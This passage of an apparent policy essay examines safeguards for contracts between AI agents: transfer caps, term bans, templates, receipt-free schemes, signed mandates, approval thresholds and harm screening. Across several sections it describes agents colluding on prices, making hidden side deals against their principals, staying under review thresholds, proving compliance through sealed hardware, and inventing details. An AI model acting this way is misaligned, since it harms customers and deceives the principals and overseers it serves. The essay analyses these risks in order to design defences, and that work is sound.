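If the other firm keeps, keeping earns 10 and departing earns $12-T$, so keeping is better when $T$ is above 2. If the other firm departs, keeping earns $2+T$ and departing earns 6, so keeping is better when $T$ is above 4. If the firms set $T$ as high as the cap allows, a single week ends like this:

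| Cap on the transfer | Depot upkeep | Price floor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Both firms skip the upkeep | Both firms undercut |
| Between 2 and 4 | Both pay or both skip | Both hold the price or both undercut |
| Above 4 | Both pay | Both hold the price |

At exactly 2, a firm that expects the other to keep is indifferent, so the contract gives it no reason to keep. In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With $T=3$, a firm does better by keeping if it thinks the other is more likely to keep than to depart. With $T=3.5$, it does better by keeping if it thinks the chance that the other will keep is above one in four.

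The two contracts have the same payoffs, so a cap affects them in the same way. No cap can block the price floor without also blocking the depot contract. Blocking a price floor saves 4 a week across all parties, and blocking a depot contract costs 10, so a cap of 2 or less is worthwhile only if the operator receives more than two and a half times as many price floors as depot contracts.

A cap on transfers makes a commitment unenforceable when a party would gain more than the cap by breaking it. Five sellers sharing a monopoly profit of 20 would each gain 16 by briefly undercutting the rest, so a cap of 5 would leave a one-week price floor among them unenforceable while the depot contract still worked. The cap would also block any honest project in which a party could gain more than 5 by walking away. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) acknowledge the same tension in *Get It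 in Writing*, the conference version of their paper on the formal-contracting theorem. The theorem's rich contract space allows transfers as large as anything a player could win or lose in the whole game. They note that a designer who wants fair outcomes has to limit transfers and may lose some of the total gain as a result.

The better argument for a cap is that it limits how much a firm can lose if its agent signs a foolish contract. For this to work, the cap has to apply to the total two parties owe each other, because otherwise they could split a penalty of 10 into ten contracts of 1. It also has to include payments made on signing, which Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts allow in addition to later transfers. Penalties that involve no payment, such as losing access to a shared warehouse, are harder to count.

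### Which facts a contract may depend on

The depot contract penalises a firm for skipping an upkeep payment, while the price floor penalises a firm for charging its customers too little. An operator can therefore block the price floor and still allow the depot contract by banning any contract between competitors that makes a payment depend on the price either of them charges its customers.

The rule works because it uses information that the payoffs leave out. It also requires the operator to know what the data in a contract mean, so the operator has to supply the facts or check their source, for example by reading upkeep payments directly from the depot's account.

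Some honest contracts between competitors depend on customer prices. A haulier with too much work may pass a job to a rival for a share of what the customer pays, and two small firms may bid together for a job that neither could do alone. The operator can make exceptions for such contracts, but a cartel will then try to fit its deal into an exception.

The parties can also replace the banned fact with a proxy. A firm that cuts its price will usually attract more work, so the contract could make any firm that carries more than 100 loads a week pay the other. *Get It in Writing* shows that a contract doesn't need to mention actions at all if the state of the world after one player departs from the agreed actions always differs from the state after everyone follows them, and each player's departure leaves a different trace. The contract can then base every penalty on the states before and after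 the players act. Christoffersen and colleagues present this as an advantage because such contracts are simpler. But it also means that an operator achieves little by banning an action from contracts if the action's consequences reveal it.

Most proxies are less reliable than that. A firm may carry more loads because a customer had a busy week, or cut its price and attract nobody. Let $p$ be the chance that the proxy flags a firm that did cut its price, and $f$ the chance that it flags a firm that didn't. Each flagged firm pays the other $T$. If the other firm keeps, a firm that also keeps expects to pay and receive the same amount, so it earns 10 on average. If it departs, it earns

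$$12-(p-f)\,T.$$

The same adjustment applies when the other firm departs. A transfer of $T$ based on a proxy therefore works like a transfer of $(p-f)T$ based on the true fact. If the proxy catches 80% of price cuts and wrongly flags 20% of honest weeks, a transfer of 5 has the effect of a transfer of 3. For the effect to exceed 4, the firms would have to set the transfer above 6.67.

The cap becomes useful when it is combined with the ban on customer prices. With transfers capped at 5, the depot contract still works fully, because it depends on an exact record of payments. The price floor has to rely on a proxy, which reduces its effective transfer to 3, so it holds only if each firm expects the other to keep to it. With a worse proxy, for which $p-f$ is 0.3, the effective transfer is 1.5 and the floor fails. The calculation assumes that firms care only about their average earnings in a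 single week. Patient firms could sustain the floor with a smaller transfer, as they can without any contract. The combination also depends on honest contracts having better data than cartels do, which will be true of an upkeep bill but less so of, for example, the quality of a repair.

### Who may sign, and for how long

An operator could forbid competitors to contract with each other. That would stop the price floor however the parties worded it, but it would also stop competing firms from agreeing to share the depot. A narrower ban on contracts between a worker agent and the agent that checks it is easier to justify, because they have few honest reasons to pay each other. The same is true of a trader and whoever decides the order of its trades.

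Parties can get round these bans by going through someone else. Two competing hauliers might each sign a contract with the same fuel supplier, which pays a rebate to any haulier that keeps its prices up. Or a firm could create a new agent with no visible connection to it. Enforcing a rule about who may contract therefore requires knowing who is behind each agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current agent protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that links each agent to an identified legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that the system checks whenever the agent acts. The proposal is still a design, and the remaining work includes a formal threat model and empirical testing. The proposal also does little about participants who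 stay outside the registry.

Marshall and Marx show in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that the rules for registering bidders and releasing information during an auction can completely prevent some kinds of collusion, or unintentionally make them easier.

Limiting how long a contract lasts is only a limited defense against cartels. If the price floor can last only a week, both firms will renew it every week because each earns more with it than without it. The depot contract may need to last longer. Suppose the depot needs a new roof costing 60, and firm A will pay for it if B contributes 5 a week for six weeks. If no contract may last more than two weeks, A can be sure of getting back only 10 and may decide not to replace the roof. A right to leave the contract early would have a similar effect.

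A time limit caps the damage from a mistake and lets the operator reconsider at each renewal. It also prevents a seller from locking in a pricing program for years, as in Salcedo's model of collusion, although Lamba and Zhuk found that collusion can survive frequent revision. Parties could get around the limit with automatic renewal, or with a deposit that they recover only by signing the next contract. The operator should count either arrangement as one long contract.

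### Templates or free text

An operator can impose these limits either by publishing a list of banned terms or by accepting only commitments that fit published templates. A list of banned terms leaves room for unusual honest deals, but it stops only the tricks that the operator has thought of, and language models are good at rewording banned terms. With templates, the parties must instead fit their deal into a permitted form or ask for case-by-case review.

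Templates also have loopholes, mostly in the blanks that agents fill in. A checker could disguise a bribe from the worker by using an ordinary delivery template to sell the worker a worthless market report for 100. The operator therefore has to restrict what goes into the blanks and consider what several permitted contracts could do together.

Narrow templates need not reduce agents' total reward much when the designer understands the problem. Christoffersen and colleagues gave learning agents contract templates with one number to fill in. In a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, the agents could agree only on a payment of between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of rubbish removed. With a training method that let agents try many contracts before choosing, they earned at least as much in total as centrally controlled agents in nearly all tests of the three more complex games.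 But the researchers wrote each template by hand, knowing what the agents were failing to do, and they point out that the cause of the trouble won't always be so obvious.

The most direct comparison between templates and free text comes from CT-Bench, a board game that Wyse and colleagues released in July 2026. Two agents cross a board of sixteen squares, using a chip of the square's colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't gets nothing. Agents can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises unless a contract covers them.

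Six language models, instructed to be selfish, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could finish alone, on 40 only one could, and on the remaining 20 each needed exactly two chips from the other. On those last 20 boards, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract. The rate was 79% with a programmatic contract, which lists the squares each player will supply chips for and is enforced by code, and 46% with a natural-language contract, which a judge model interprets from the negotiation.

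Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found only three errors, though the check doesn't show how often the judge wrongly refused a move. Free-text and programmatic contracts both covered about 2.6 squares a game, and the players needed 4, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. Agents with free-text contracts mostly didn't do so. They proposed 1.4 further deals a game, compared with 3.0 under programmatic contracts, and accepted half as many. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under programmatic contracts. The agents seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it settled everything, while a list of squares made it easier to see what was missing.

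The results come from small boards, mostly with one run per board. GPT-4.1, the only model with five runs, varied most under the free-text contract, where the share of games that both players finished differed by 10 percentage points between runs, although the ranking of contract types stayed the same. None of the games tested collusion. Even so, the finding is encouraging for operators, who would prefer templates anyway because a program can check them. A template that only lets agents assign chips to squares also prevents them from writing a price floor into the contract.

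The items a template lets the parties exchange also affect how they divide the gains. In another version of the game, agents agreed how many points each would pay the other on reaching the goal, up to 20. Where only one player needed help, 39% of boards produced a contract that paid only one side. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%. In one negotiation, the dependent player agreed to pay 18 points and receive none. When the same models bargained over squares instead, 49% of contracts on these boards gave both sides the same number.

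A one-sided contract can still be worth signing. A stranded player scores nothing, while finishing by the shortest route earns about 70 points, so giving up 18 of them for help is much better than refusing. The limit of 20 kept final scores from going below zero but didn't make the division fair. Information affected the division more. When each GPT-4.1 player could see the other's position and chips, the stronger side negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. A principal in a weak position may therefore want a template that doesn't reveal how badly it needs the deal.

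### Denying the parties proof

All of these limits specify what the system should refuse. An operator can also try to make a collusive deal worthless by ensuring that nobody can prove they kept their side, because a buyer who can't check what was delivered has little reason to pay.

The idea comes from elections. A voting booth protects people from vote buyers because they can promise to vote one way and secretly vote another. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* that electronic voting schemes had lost this protection, because the information that let voters check the count also worked as a receipt they could show to a buyer. More general methods for computing a shared result from private inputs had the same flaw. Tuinstra and Benaloh designed the first scheme with *receipt-freeness*, meaning that voters could verify the result but could not prove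 how they had voted.

Receipt-freeness, which prevents voters from proving how they voted, is stronger than ordinary privacy because it has to hold even if the voter wants to give proof. But a buyer could still pay people to stay at home or hand over their voting keys, as Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) note in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*. Their scheme lets a voter give the buyer a fake key that looks real. A ballot cast with the fake key doesn't count, and the voter casts the real one anonymously.

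They also exclude write-in votes, because a buyer could tell a voter to write in a random string of letters and then look for it in the published results. Any free-text field in a public contract could carry the same kind of proof, or a signal to a cartel partner, which is another argument for templates.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adapted the idea for votes on a public ledger in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. His scheme works as follows:

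1. Each participant registers a public key and pays a deposit. The matching private key lets the participant sign messages. Anyone else who gets hold of it can take the deposit.
2. During the voting period, participants post encrypted messages that only the operator can read. A message either casts a vote or replaces the participant's key with a new one, and the participant signs it with their current key.
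3. The operator decrypts the messages in order. It ignores any message signed with an old key, and a later valid vote replaces an earlier one.
4. After the deadline, the operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the rules without revealing any vote.

Suppose Alice wants to sell her vote for option A. She can point to a message on the ledger and prove that it contains a vote for A. But she may have changed her key before sending it and used the new key to vote for B, in which case the operator ignored the message she is showing. She can't prove that she didn't. If she sells her key, she and the buyer can race to replace it, and the buyer has only an even chance of winning. The buyer can also take her deposit, which gives her a reason not to sell the key.

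Replies to the proposal described weaknesses in the ordering of messages. The first person to post can show that no earlier key change exists. If that person votes and then switches to a key that nobody holds, the buyer can see that the vote is final. Buterin answered that voting software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opens, which would make it hard to post first. A buyer who knows that one of two voters complied, but not which, could also pay each of them half the price.

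The scheme relies on the operator to keep votes secret. *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, specifies a working version in which a dishonest operator can break the protection against collusion but can't censor votes or falsify the count. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) calls this dependence on a central authority the scheme's one major flaw. Splitting the operator's secret among a committee would help. The Defiant reports that a newer protocol does this for votes and auctions, but it can only add votes up, because anything more complex takes too much computation. According to Unchained, Buterin has argued that using encryption to hide a program's workings could in theory remove the need for a trusted committee.

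### Why trade is harder to hide than a vote

Preventing agents from proving what they did works best when many others are acting too. Juels and colleagues give the example of a vote buyer who knows that every voter except the targeted one will choose the Republican. A single vote for the Democrat then reveals what the targeted voter did, however good the cryptography. The same problem arises in a market with only two firms. If A has held its price and its customers leave for B, A has a good idea of what B did.

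Trade also leaves traces outside the system. Customers have to know a price before they can pay it, and a rival can pose as a customer. Auctions are closer to voting because bids can be sealed, but someone has to win. In *Receipt-free Electronic Auction Schemes Using Homomorphic Encryption*, Chen, Lee and Kim criticise an earlier scheme because the auctioneers learned who had won. A dishonest auctioneer could tell the leader of a bidding ring, who would punish any member who had disobeyed and won. The scheme protected only losing bidders, whose disobedience hadn't harmed the leader. Chen and colleagues conceal the winner from everyone except the seller, who has no wish to help a ring that lowers the price. That might work for a licence or a digital good, but not for a road repair, because everyone can see which company turns up.

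Honest contracts also need proof of performance. Escrow can't pay for the depot's upkeep without evidence that a firm contributed, so an operator that hid all such evidence would have no useful service to offer.

Buterin lists an attack that his scheme doesn't stop, in which the voter's key sits inside trusted hardware that allows only key changes the buyer would know about. The Airlock, the sealed environment that Ciliberto and colleagues propose for hired agents, is similar hardware. An AI agent that can run in such an environment can give a partner in collusion the assurance that a human vote seller can't. An operator that relies on denying colluders proof would therefore have to control where the agents run.

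The approach is more promising when several checkers report on one worker. If each reports to the principal in secret, and the principal acts without revealing who reported, a worker that has paid them all to stay silent can't tell which one broke the deal.

Elsewhere, an operator may be able to make evidence less reliable without removing it. This reduces $p-f$ in the earlier calculation and makes every penalty less effective. In *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) studied procurement by Japan's infrastructure ministry, which awards about 15,000 construction contracts a year. Until 2005 the ministry nearly always chose the lowest bid. It then began to score each firm by dividing a quality rating by the bid, and to choose the highest score. A committee of engineers gave the ratings, and firms couldn't predict them exactly.

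The average winning bid fell from 94.7% to 89.5% of the maximum the ministry would pay. If the firms had been competing, it should have risen as they offered better quality and charged more for it. Ortner and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of policing a cartel. Members could see each other's bids and ratings but not the proposals behind them. When a firm that was supposed to lose got a high rating, the others couldn't tell whether it had cheated or been lucky.

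The ministry was also opening its auctions to more bidders at the time, which could have lowered prices by itself. But in most regions, large contracts were already open to all qualified firms, and their prices also fell when scoring began. Scoring changed several things at once, so uncertainty probably accounts for only part of the fall. The result suggests that openness is not always safer, and Ortner and colleagues warn that publishing the proposals, or rating them by a fixed formula, could make collusion easier.

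Secrecy can also help a cartel. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from its members when it feared one of them would cheat. A member who didn't know the bid couldn't be sure of undercutting it. They estimate that choosing the bid partly at random and keeping it secret could raise the ring's profits by about 56%. An operator should therefore try to hide who broke an agreement but let would-be cheats see the price they have to beat.

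## Requiring the principal's approval for binding terms

A contract can fit the operator's templates and still be one the principal would have rejected. For example, the depot contract may contain only permitted terms, yet it leaves firm A with $5,000 a week when A could have had $6,000 without a contract. The next safeguard is therefore that no contract binds A until A has either approved it or signed a mandate that covers it.

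### When an agent's deal binds its principal

The law has two main tests for whether a human agent can bind its principal. An agent has *actual authority* to do what its principal has told it to do, expressly or by implication. It has *apparent authority* to do what the principal has led the other side to reasonably believe it may do, whatever the principal said in private. Suppose A tells its depot manager to sign nothing above $5,000 a week, but introduces the manager to B as the person who handles all depot business. If the manager signs for $8,000 a week, the contract probably binds A, because B had no way to know about the limit. A has a much better case for escaping the contract if B knew about the limit or bribed the manager to ignore it.

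An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these tests apply to it only by analogy. US statutes focus instead on whoever uses the software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable. Both statutes date from a time when such programs mostly placed routine orders. A principal whose agent makes a foolish deal has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

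The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, sets rules for deciding whose action it is when an automated system acts. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised them. As an exception, Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other side from relying on an action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it.

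Firm A would struggle to escape its depot contract this way. It would have to show that B knew, or should have known, that A did not expect to pay an extra $5,000 a week, and B could reply that it had struck a good bargain. If B's agent had offered A's agent a favour in return, B's agent would certainly have known this. But Article 8 leaves open whether B counts as knowing what only its agent knew.

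Much of the law on liability for AI agents' actions remains unsettled in 2026. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects US courts to ask whether the company or person that deployed an agent authorised its actions. The agent's supplier may be liable too. One court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped defendants who built, changed or used an AI system from blaming the AI for the harm.

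The principal's permission may also not be enough. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging into users' Amazon accounts at the users' request but without Amazon's permission. The case is on appeal. Few disputes over deals between agents from different suppliers have reached the courts yet.

An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring its members to agree, as Article 7 allows, that a commitment binds a principal only if the principal's signature covers it. B's agent can then check the signature before the deal, and nobody has to argue afterwards about what A seemed to have authorised. The rule works only among members. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that private agreements about who is responsible don't bind consumers or regulators.

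### What the principal signs

Payment companies have built the most detailed approval systems so far. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and further work on the specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. A purchase in the user's absence works like this:

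1. The agent writes down what it believes the user wants, including any limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires it to repeat this back to the user.
2. A *trusted surface*, meaning a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the terms to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, which creates two signed "open" mandates. One covers what the agent may buy and the other covers how it may pay. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
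3. The agent shops. When it finds a suitable purchase, the merchant signs the basket, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket with its own key.
4. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the user's limits. The company that supplies the card or account separately checks the payment limits before it releases the means to pay.
5. Each sends back a signed receipt. The agent may not present the open mandate for a different basket unless the previous attempt was rejected, although a user can authorise repeat payments.

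If the user is present, the agent has no discretion at the end, because the user signs the final basket and payment directly.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on payments, including who may receive the money, the smallest and largest amount, the dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft of a similar system developed with Google, describes one user who approves three tennis balls for $5.99 and another who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. The first approval lasts about 15 minutes. The second lasts between a day and 30 days, and the agent's signature on the final purchase lasts about five minutes.

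| | Approval of a final deal | Mandate signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal signs | The exact goods, price and payee | Limits on goods, payees, amounts and dates |
| What the agent may settle alone | Nothing | Anything within the limits |
| What the counterparty can verify | The principal approved this deal | The principal set these limits, this agent may use them, and the deal fits those the counterparty checks |

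In Mastercard's draft, software enforces the amount and the payee, but product name, brand, colour and size only provide context, so a racket of the wrong brand might pass. According to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, Verifiable Intent's limits also don't account for changes in circumstances before the agent acts. An agent could still hold a valid mandate to buy food for a party that the user has cancelled.

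Both systems show each company only the part of the record it needs. This helps the buyer, since a shop that knew about the $300 limit might ask for $300. AP2 sends the payment limits to the companies handling the payment and not to the merchant, but it allows one company to fill several of these roles.

A valid mandate doesn't prove that the deal is good for the user. Suppose the racket and balls are available for $220, and the agent pays the shop $300 in return for a favour. Every signature is valid and the amount is within the limit, so the mandate caps the user's loss at $80 but doesn't prevent it.

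AP2 would need new kinds of limit before an operator could use it for the depot contract, which involves deposits and penalties as well as purchases. The protocol allows these, as long as whoever defines them also specifies how to test them. Firm A could then sign a mandate that names B, caps the weekly penalty and the total A could owe, sets an end date and rules out automatic renewal. If a company checking a mandate doesn't recognise one of its limits, AP2 requires it to treat the limit as unmet. This rule is important to copy because an escrow service that ignored a limit it didn't understand could enforce contracts that A never authorised.

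The approval is also only as reliable as the screen that shows the user the terms. AP2's *Agent Authorization* permits the agent's supplier to run the trusted surface and sign mandates for the user, provided the agent can't access the signing key. The other parties then have to trust the supplier. In AP2's example request, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate as separate pieces of data. An implementation must check that the two match, or build the screen from the mandate, because otherwise a user could read one deal and sign another. The units also need care, because the payment documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example.

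### How carefully people approve

This safeguard depends on the principal reading each request before approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users before running commands or changing files, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

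Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

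Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual review, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall over a session fits fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Some people also find a dangerous command harder to recognise than a bad price. The study is still a serious warning for anyone whose agent would ask them to approve dozens of small deals a day.

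People were far more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may often have wanted something different rather than spotted a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. This is a good reason to ask a principal for one considered decision about a mandate instead of many small ones. A principal who gets too many requests may also find a way to stop them. 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands.

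Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with no approval step. In December 2025, agents interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting their principals, who exchanged the goods afterwards. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

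A quick check would have caught some of the mistakes. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, chatted about moving into a new home, a detail it had apparently invented. In a more serious negotiation, the other side might rely on a made-up detail like that.

People found it harder to notice when their terms were worse. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods, and in two of them each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness. The stronger model sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and the weaker model sold the same ruby for $35. A principal who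 saw only the $35 offer could read it carefully and still approve it.

These were small trades among colleagues, and Anthropic stresses that the experiment isn't a model for how people should deploy agents. It also concludes that legal frameworks for such deals don't exist yet. Rules on electronic agents have existed for a long time, but the conclusion is fair insofar as it's uncertain who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

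### Setting the threshold for a review

Someone has to decide which deals an agent may close alone. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, took up the question in March 2026 in *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin on Mondaq, the paper calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must defer to a person, especially where a decision could change someone's legal position, and warns against human involvement that amounts to rubber-stamping. The paper is meant to prompt debate, not set policy, and Lewis Silkin criticises it for offering few remedies, so designers will have to work out the thresholds themselves.

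A review is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let $q$ be the chance that an unreviewed deal is bad, $L$ the loss from a bad deal, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of the review. The principal should review the deal if

$$d\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose that 2% of the depot contracts A's agent brings back are like the bad one, which costs A $1,000 a week compared with having no contract. A careful review takes $100 of staff time and catches 80% of them. If A can't leave the contract for $n$ weeks, the average saving from a review is

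$$0.8 \times 0.02 \times \$1{,}000 \times n = \$16n.$$

This exceeds $100 when $n$ is seven or more. A could therefore let its agent sign contracts of up to six weeks and review longer ones itself. The same calculation gives a price threshold if the loss from a bad deal grows with the deal's price.

A right to leave early makes a review less valuable. Suppose A would notice the loss after four weeks and could then leave with two weeks' notice. A would lose at most $6,000, however long the contract was due to run, so a review would save $96 on average, slightly less than it costs. But this assumes that A notices the loss, and the participants in Project Deal mostly didn't realise when they had done badly.

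The threshold also depends on how attentive the reviewer is. If A's reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad contracts, like Anthropic's testers, a $100 review would save $2.72 for each week of the contract, so it would be worthwhile only for contracts of 37 weeks or more. A quick glance costs much less than $100, but each extra request may make the reviewer less attentive to the others. A designer should consider both that effect and the delay when deciding whether to request a glance at every deal.

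Averages are a poor guide when a single bad deal could ruin the principal or when an action can't be undone, such as revealing a trade secret. An operator should require approval for irreversible actions whatever the price.

An agent that knows the threshold can stay below it, for example by signing the bad contract for six weeks and then signing it again. The threshold should therefore apply to the total across all of A's contracts with B, like a cap on transfers. A should also review some small deals at random. If each deal has a 10% chance of review, A has about an 88% chance of reviewing at least one of any 20.

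Software can check the remaining deals against the mandate and send any unusual ones to the principal. Claude Code's automated check works in a similar way. When it blocks an action, the agent can usually look for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. A marketplace could suspend an agent's right to sign alone if it keeps proposing deals outside its mandate. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, though, Anthropic's check missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An operator also has to make sure that a model checking the deals has nothing to gain from approving them.

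### What the approval screen must show

The screen should give the principal the facts it needs to reject a bad deal, in ordinary language. For a 26-week version of A's depot contract, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the other party? | Firm B, a competitor |
| What does A pay? | $5,000 every week, plus a $5,000 penalty in any week when B pays for upkeep and A doesn't |
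| What is the most A could owe? | $260,000 over 26 weeks |
| How does A do compared with no contract? | $5,000 a week instead of $6,000 |
| What decides whether A owes the penalty? | Payments into the depot's account |
| When can A leave? | After 26 weeks |
| What other contracts link A, B and their agents? | None on record |
| What has A's agent told B about A? | A plans to use the depot for at least a year |

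The comparison with having no contract would probably be enough to stop this deal. It's also the hardest line to fill in, and the agent that negotiated the contract shouldn't supply it. A could use its own accounts from before the contract. For a one-off purchase, the operator could show what similar goods have recently sold for, which would have helped the owner of the ruby. But detailed price records can also help sellers police a cartel, so an average over many trades is safer than a list of who paid what.

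The last two lines of the table cover things a principal would otherwise be unlikely to ask about. The operator can fill in the contracts from its own registry. It needs the record of the negotiation to fill in the agent's statements, and a language model may have to pick out the important ones. The screen should mark these as a model's summary, since the principal is relying on that model to leave nothing out.

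### Deals that approval can't stop

A principal can approve only the terms it sees. If A's agent accepted the bad depot contract because B's agent had promised it a favour, the approval screen would show the contract but not the promise. The promise is the hidden side contract in Tirole's model, and a signed mandate doesn't reveal it. An operator can refuse to enforce any contract that lacks the principals' signatures, so the agents would have to trust each other or find another service to enforce their side deal. Some collusion doesn't involve a promise. Most of the colluding pairs in Cahyono's experiment drifted into it, so there were no terms for a principal to review.

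A good approval screen can still make side contracts less profitable. If A rejects a contract because its terms are bad, A's agent can't trade A's money for a favour. The principal can also look for patterns, such as regular payments of $295 to the same shop by an agent with a $300 limit.

Requiring the principals' approval does not protect customers from the price floor. Both firms gain from it, so a clear and honest approval screen would only make them more willing to sign, and nobody asks for the customers' approval.

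Approval protects customers only when a firm would refuse to fix prices but its agent has begun to do so anyway, a possibility the DRCF paper warns about. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to have people regularly review their agents' work, including pricing information. An honest firm might discover the problem that way. If the firms want the price floor, signing the contract will make it harder for them to blame their agents later, but the contract will still take effect unless somebody checks what it does to customers.

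## Screening contracts for harm to third parties

Since templates and approval can both let the price floor through, the operator also has to screen contracts for harm to outsiders. The test compares outsiders' position with the contract against their position without it. If $V$ measures how well off a group of outsiders is, the harm to that group is

$$H = V_{\text{without}} - V_{\text{with}}.$$

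With the figures used so far, in thousands of dollars a week, $H$ is −2 for the depot contract, because other hauliers who cross the yard gain from it, and 12 for the price floor. A screen that stopped every contract with a positive $H$ would therefore block the price floor and allow the depot contract, whereas a cap on transfers treats them identically.

### Choosing the baseline

Many cases depend on what "without the contract" means. Suppose A and B are patient and already keep prices high by watching each other. A contract that fixes the same prices changes nothing for customers this week, so a screen based on what would have happened anyway finds no harm. If the high price would have lasted with probability $h$, the expected harm is $12(1-h)$, which is only 3 when $h$ is three quarters. Such a screen is most lenient where competition is weakest. Firms could also exploit it by raising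 prices for a month before they apply.

Comparing the contract with a competitive market again gives a harm of 12. But the same baseline would make the depot contract look harmful, because customers in that market pay high prices while it is in force, even though it has no effect on those prices. A workable rule is to assume competition when judging terms that affect how the parties compete, and to predict actual conduct when judging the rest.

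A prediction of what would happen without a contract can also count in the contract's favour. Suppose B will close next month unless it can share A's lorries. Sharing would make the two firms compete less than they did last month, but without it customers would have only one firm left. The parties will supply the forecast and have a reason to make it gloomy, so the operator should ask for evidence that predates the deal, such as B's accounts.

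Rivals' losses need different treatment, because a screen that counted business lost to a competitor would stop nearly every sale. A rival has a better complaint if a clause stops others from dealing with it on equal terms. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) describes a contract between the T-shirt maker Gildan and the wholesaler S&S, which allegedly barred Gildan from offering S&S's competitors some of the prices and discounts that S&S received. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation in October 2026, after the companies changed the contract to leave Gildan free to set its terms for other wholesalers. Gildan and S&S were supplier and customer, so a screen that examined only contracts between competitors would have missed the clause.

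The operator must also decide whether one group's gain can offset another's loss. If A and B agree to deliver at night, customers might save 5 a week while residents along the road lose sleep worth 3. The net gain is 2, but the residents receive none of the saving. A screen should therefore report $H$ separately for each group and leave the trade-off to a person.

### How competition law sorts agreements

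Competition authorities don't calculate $H$ for every agreement. They condemn some kinds without measuring the effect on prices, because experience has shown that these are almost always harmful. US lawyers call such agreements illegal *per se*, and EU lawyers say that they restrict competition "by object". They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up territories, as long as the agreement is "naked", meaning that it serves no legitimate joint project. The price floor is a naked agreement to fix prices.

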